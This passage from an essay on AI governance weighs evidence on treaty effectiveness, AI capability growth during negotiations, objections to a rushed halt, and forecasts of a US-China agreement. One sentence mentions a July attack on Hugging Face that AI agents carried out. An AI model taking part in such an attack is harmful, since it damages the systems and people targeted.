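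### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined the existing statistical research on whether treaties work in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The project took ten years, according to Hoffman's summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of countries.

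The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Z-statistics are good for judging whether an effect is real but less good for judging its size, since a bigger study gives a bigger Z-statistic for the same effect.

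Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments signed human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for breaking them.

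Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. But trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. This may be because trading partners can punish violations by withdrawing their own concessions, even if the treaty has no enforcement mechanism.

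These results weaken the case for AI proposals that consist mainly of reporting and inspection. On this evidence, governments should decide how to punish violations as well as how to detect them. However, rivals in an arms agreement can usually punish a violation without a treaty clause, by resuming what they had stopped. Inspections may therefore be more useful between the United States and China than oversight clauses were in the treaties the team studied.

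Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to be more effective, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. He and Hoffman suspect that large groups weaken the text to satisfy everyone. This favours talks between the leading AI powers over talks at the United Nations, at least at first.

The findings on timing matter most for the speed of coordination. Studies found larger effects when they measured them at a treaty's signing than at ratification, and no effect at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations, which bring publicity and contact between governments, may change behaviour more than the law does. If so, the Council of Europe's convention may already have had most of whatever effect it will have, and its long wait for ratifications matters less than it seems. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which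 case the studies attribute the effects of that decision to the signature.

The synthesis covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out the missile agreements between the superpowers and would leave out a US-China agreement on AI. Its 53 treaties are about 0.02% of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers probably chose the ones with good data. Averaging can also hide successes, since the Montreal Protocol is in the same category as environmental treaties that achieved little. Researchers often evaluate a treaty by comparing members with non-members, which is hardly possible when almost every country has joined.

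### How AI differs from the precedents

AI involves far more money than the technologies that earlier treaties restricted. Four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is roughly 100 times the yearly CFC market of the late 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. The European Union, by comparison, set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

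The evidence of danger is also harder to share. Any government with the right instruments could measure ozone for itself, but the companies that build frontier models control most of the tests of them. They have commercial reasons to keep secret what their systems can do and security reasons to hide weaknesses. If an AI disaster led to a dispute over its cause, as COVID-19 did, this secrecy would make the dispute harder to settle.

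Other differences make agreement easier. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they all depend on a handful of chip suppliers, so governments can apply limits through the supply of chips. Either advantage could disappear, and the first may already be fading. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that the rating company Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, a score of 55, compared with 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Moonshot also promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. An agreement among only the leading American companies would leave out a company with a comparable model.

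The money at stake and the disputed evidence will probably delay any decision to negotiate real limits on AI. If the United States and China did decide to negotiate, the talks could move faster than the ozone talks did, because there would be fewer participants.

### How far AI moves during a negotiation

AI models improve while governments negotiate, whereas refrigerants changed little during the CFC talks. METR tracks this improvement with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. Later estimates in 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months.

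If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a negotiation of t months.

| Precedent | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions, 5 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 14 months | 4 times | 11 times | 28 times |
| Ozone hole to Montreal Protocol, 28 months | 16 times | 128 times | About 760 times |

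The highest time horizon METR had measured by mid-2026 was at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to about 38 hours (a working week) during a five-month negotiation, and to about 2,000 hours (a working year) during a 28-month one. A rule written for a system with a 16-hour horizon could be badly out of date by the time governments signed it.

The calculation assumes that a trend will continue for more than two years, and its starting point is uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear measure of success, unlike much real work. A model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable to use without supervision. Most importantly, being able to complete tasks 128 times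 longer does not make a model 128 times more dangerous.

Safety depends on whether an agreement arrives before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. If that level were three doublings away, negotiators would have 12 months, enough time to negotiate something like the Chernobyl conventions but not the Mine Ban Treaty. If it were ten doublings away, they would have 40 months and could match the pace of the Montreal Protocol. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the growth figures alone cannot show that diplomacy is too slow.

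More capable AI could also lead governments to agree sooner. The July attack on Hugging Face happened because AI agents had become good enough to carry it out, and it made the case for an incident channel easier to explain. A president who has watched a system do a week's work in an afternoon may be more likely to believe warnings about the next one. AI could also help draft texts and check compliance. But the same progress, like a crisis, can make winning look more attractive.

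### The case against haste

A hurried agreement may be a bad one. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article about the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, gives two main disadvantages of treaties: negotiations can fail or produce something unworkable, and they are expensive long before they bring any benefit. Poirier and Hoffman add that talks can draw attention away from more important work. They doubt that new treaties outside trade and finance are worth the effort without enforcement. A weak AI treaty could do harm if governments and companies used it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

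Supporters of speed can point out that slow negotiations do not reliably produce strong rules either. After 12 years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments had a definition but no limits. The Montreal Protocol, which also started out too weak, offers weaker support for speed because its drafters had included a way to tighten it, and a rushed text might lack one.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Any authority able to stop frontier training worldwide would have great influence over economies and armies. MIRI's draft is meant to hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and somebody would have to decide when it was safe. Officials might refuse to give up their powers, or let their own governments go ahead first. Countries absent from a quick negotiation between Washington and Beijing would have little say in these decisions.

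Drafters could reduce the danger with a narrow mandate, independent courts and an expiry date that only a vote could extend. However, a single large country might block the extension while the threat remained. Supporters of restraint argue that racing also concentrates power, since the winner could gain a military advantage that no court or vote controls. That is a good argument for some agreement, but it does not justify accepting whichever one is ready first.

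Delay would also deprive people of some of AI's benefits. Wilkinson and colleagues cite economist Daron Acemoglu's conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. If those gains came evenly, a one-year delay would leave output about 0.05% lower than it would be without the delay. If AI instead raised productivity by 1% a year, the loss would be twenty times as large. MIRI's draft would let existing applications continue, so a halt would not cause all of this loss. But some new medicines may depend on models the draft would forbid, and patients who die waiting for them cannot be compensated later.

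These objections are serious for a worldwide halt but much weaker for a duty to report accidents. Such a duty forgoes almost no benefits and does not let anyone stop a competitor's research, so governments have little reason to delay it.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, thought the United States and China were unlikely to agree to limit frontier AI before 2029. The table also includes two older questions from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* and one from a play-money betting market on Manifold, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

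| Question | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029? | 4 June 2026 | 9% |
| Will the US and China sign an AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development? | 15 October 2025 | 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035, 50% before 2040 |
| Will the US and China be party to such a treaty? | 15 October 2025 | 16% in 2030, 25% in 2035 |
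| Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033? | 25 March 2026 | 23% |

All four forecasts were made before the Hugging Face attack and the September summit, so the same people might predict something different now. The first had 144 forecasters, but the second and third had 26 and 22, and few people had traded on the fourth. The gap between the forecasts for signing a treaty and for being party to it fits the slow ratifications described earlier, although with groups this small it could be due to chance.

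The 9% and the 26% could be consistent, because a treaty that only monitors AI would count for the second question but not the first, and the first has an earlier deadline. The 23% for a moratorium is harder to reconcile with the 9%, even with five more years, because Manifold's question requires a seriously enforced halt above some threshold, which is more than most limits would involve.

Forecasters became less optimistic during 2025. In December 2024, those answering Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that both countries would sign such a treaty before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2040. By October 2025, the figures had fallen to 26% and 50%. The shorter time remaining explains part of the fall in the first figure, but it hardly explains a 20-point fall for a deadline more than 14 years away. That fall more likely reflects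 the change in American policy and the Paris summit's failure to keep safety at the centre.

A smaller step also looked unlikely. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* resolves yes if the official dialogue produces a joint commitment to a shared safety test or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. Nobody had traded on it in April 2026, and the only estimate was an automated one of 7%. Bessent's later plan to exchange testing methods would not count, because both governments must commit to a single, specific framework.
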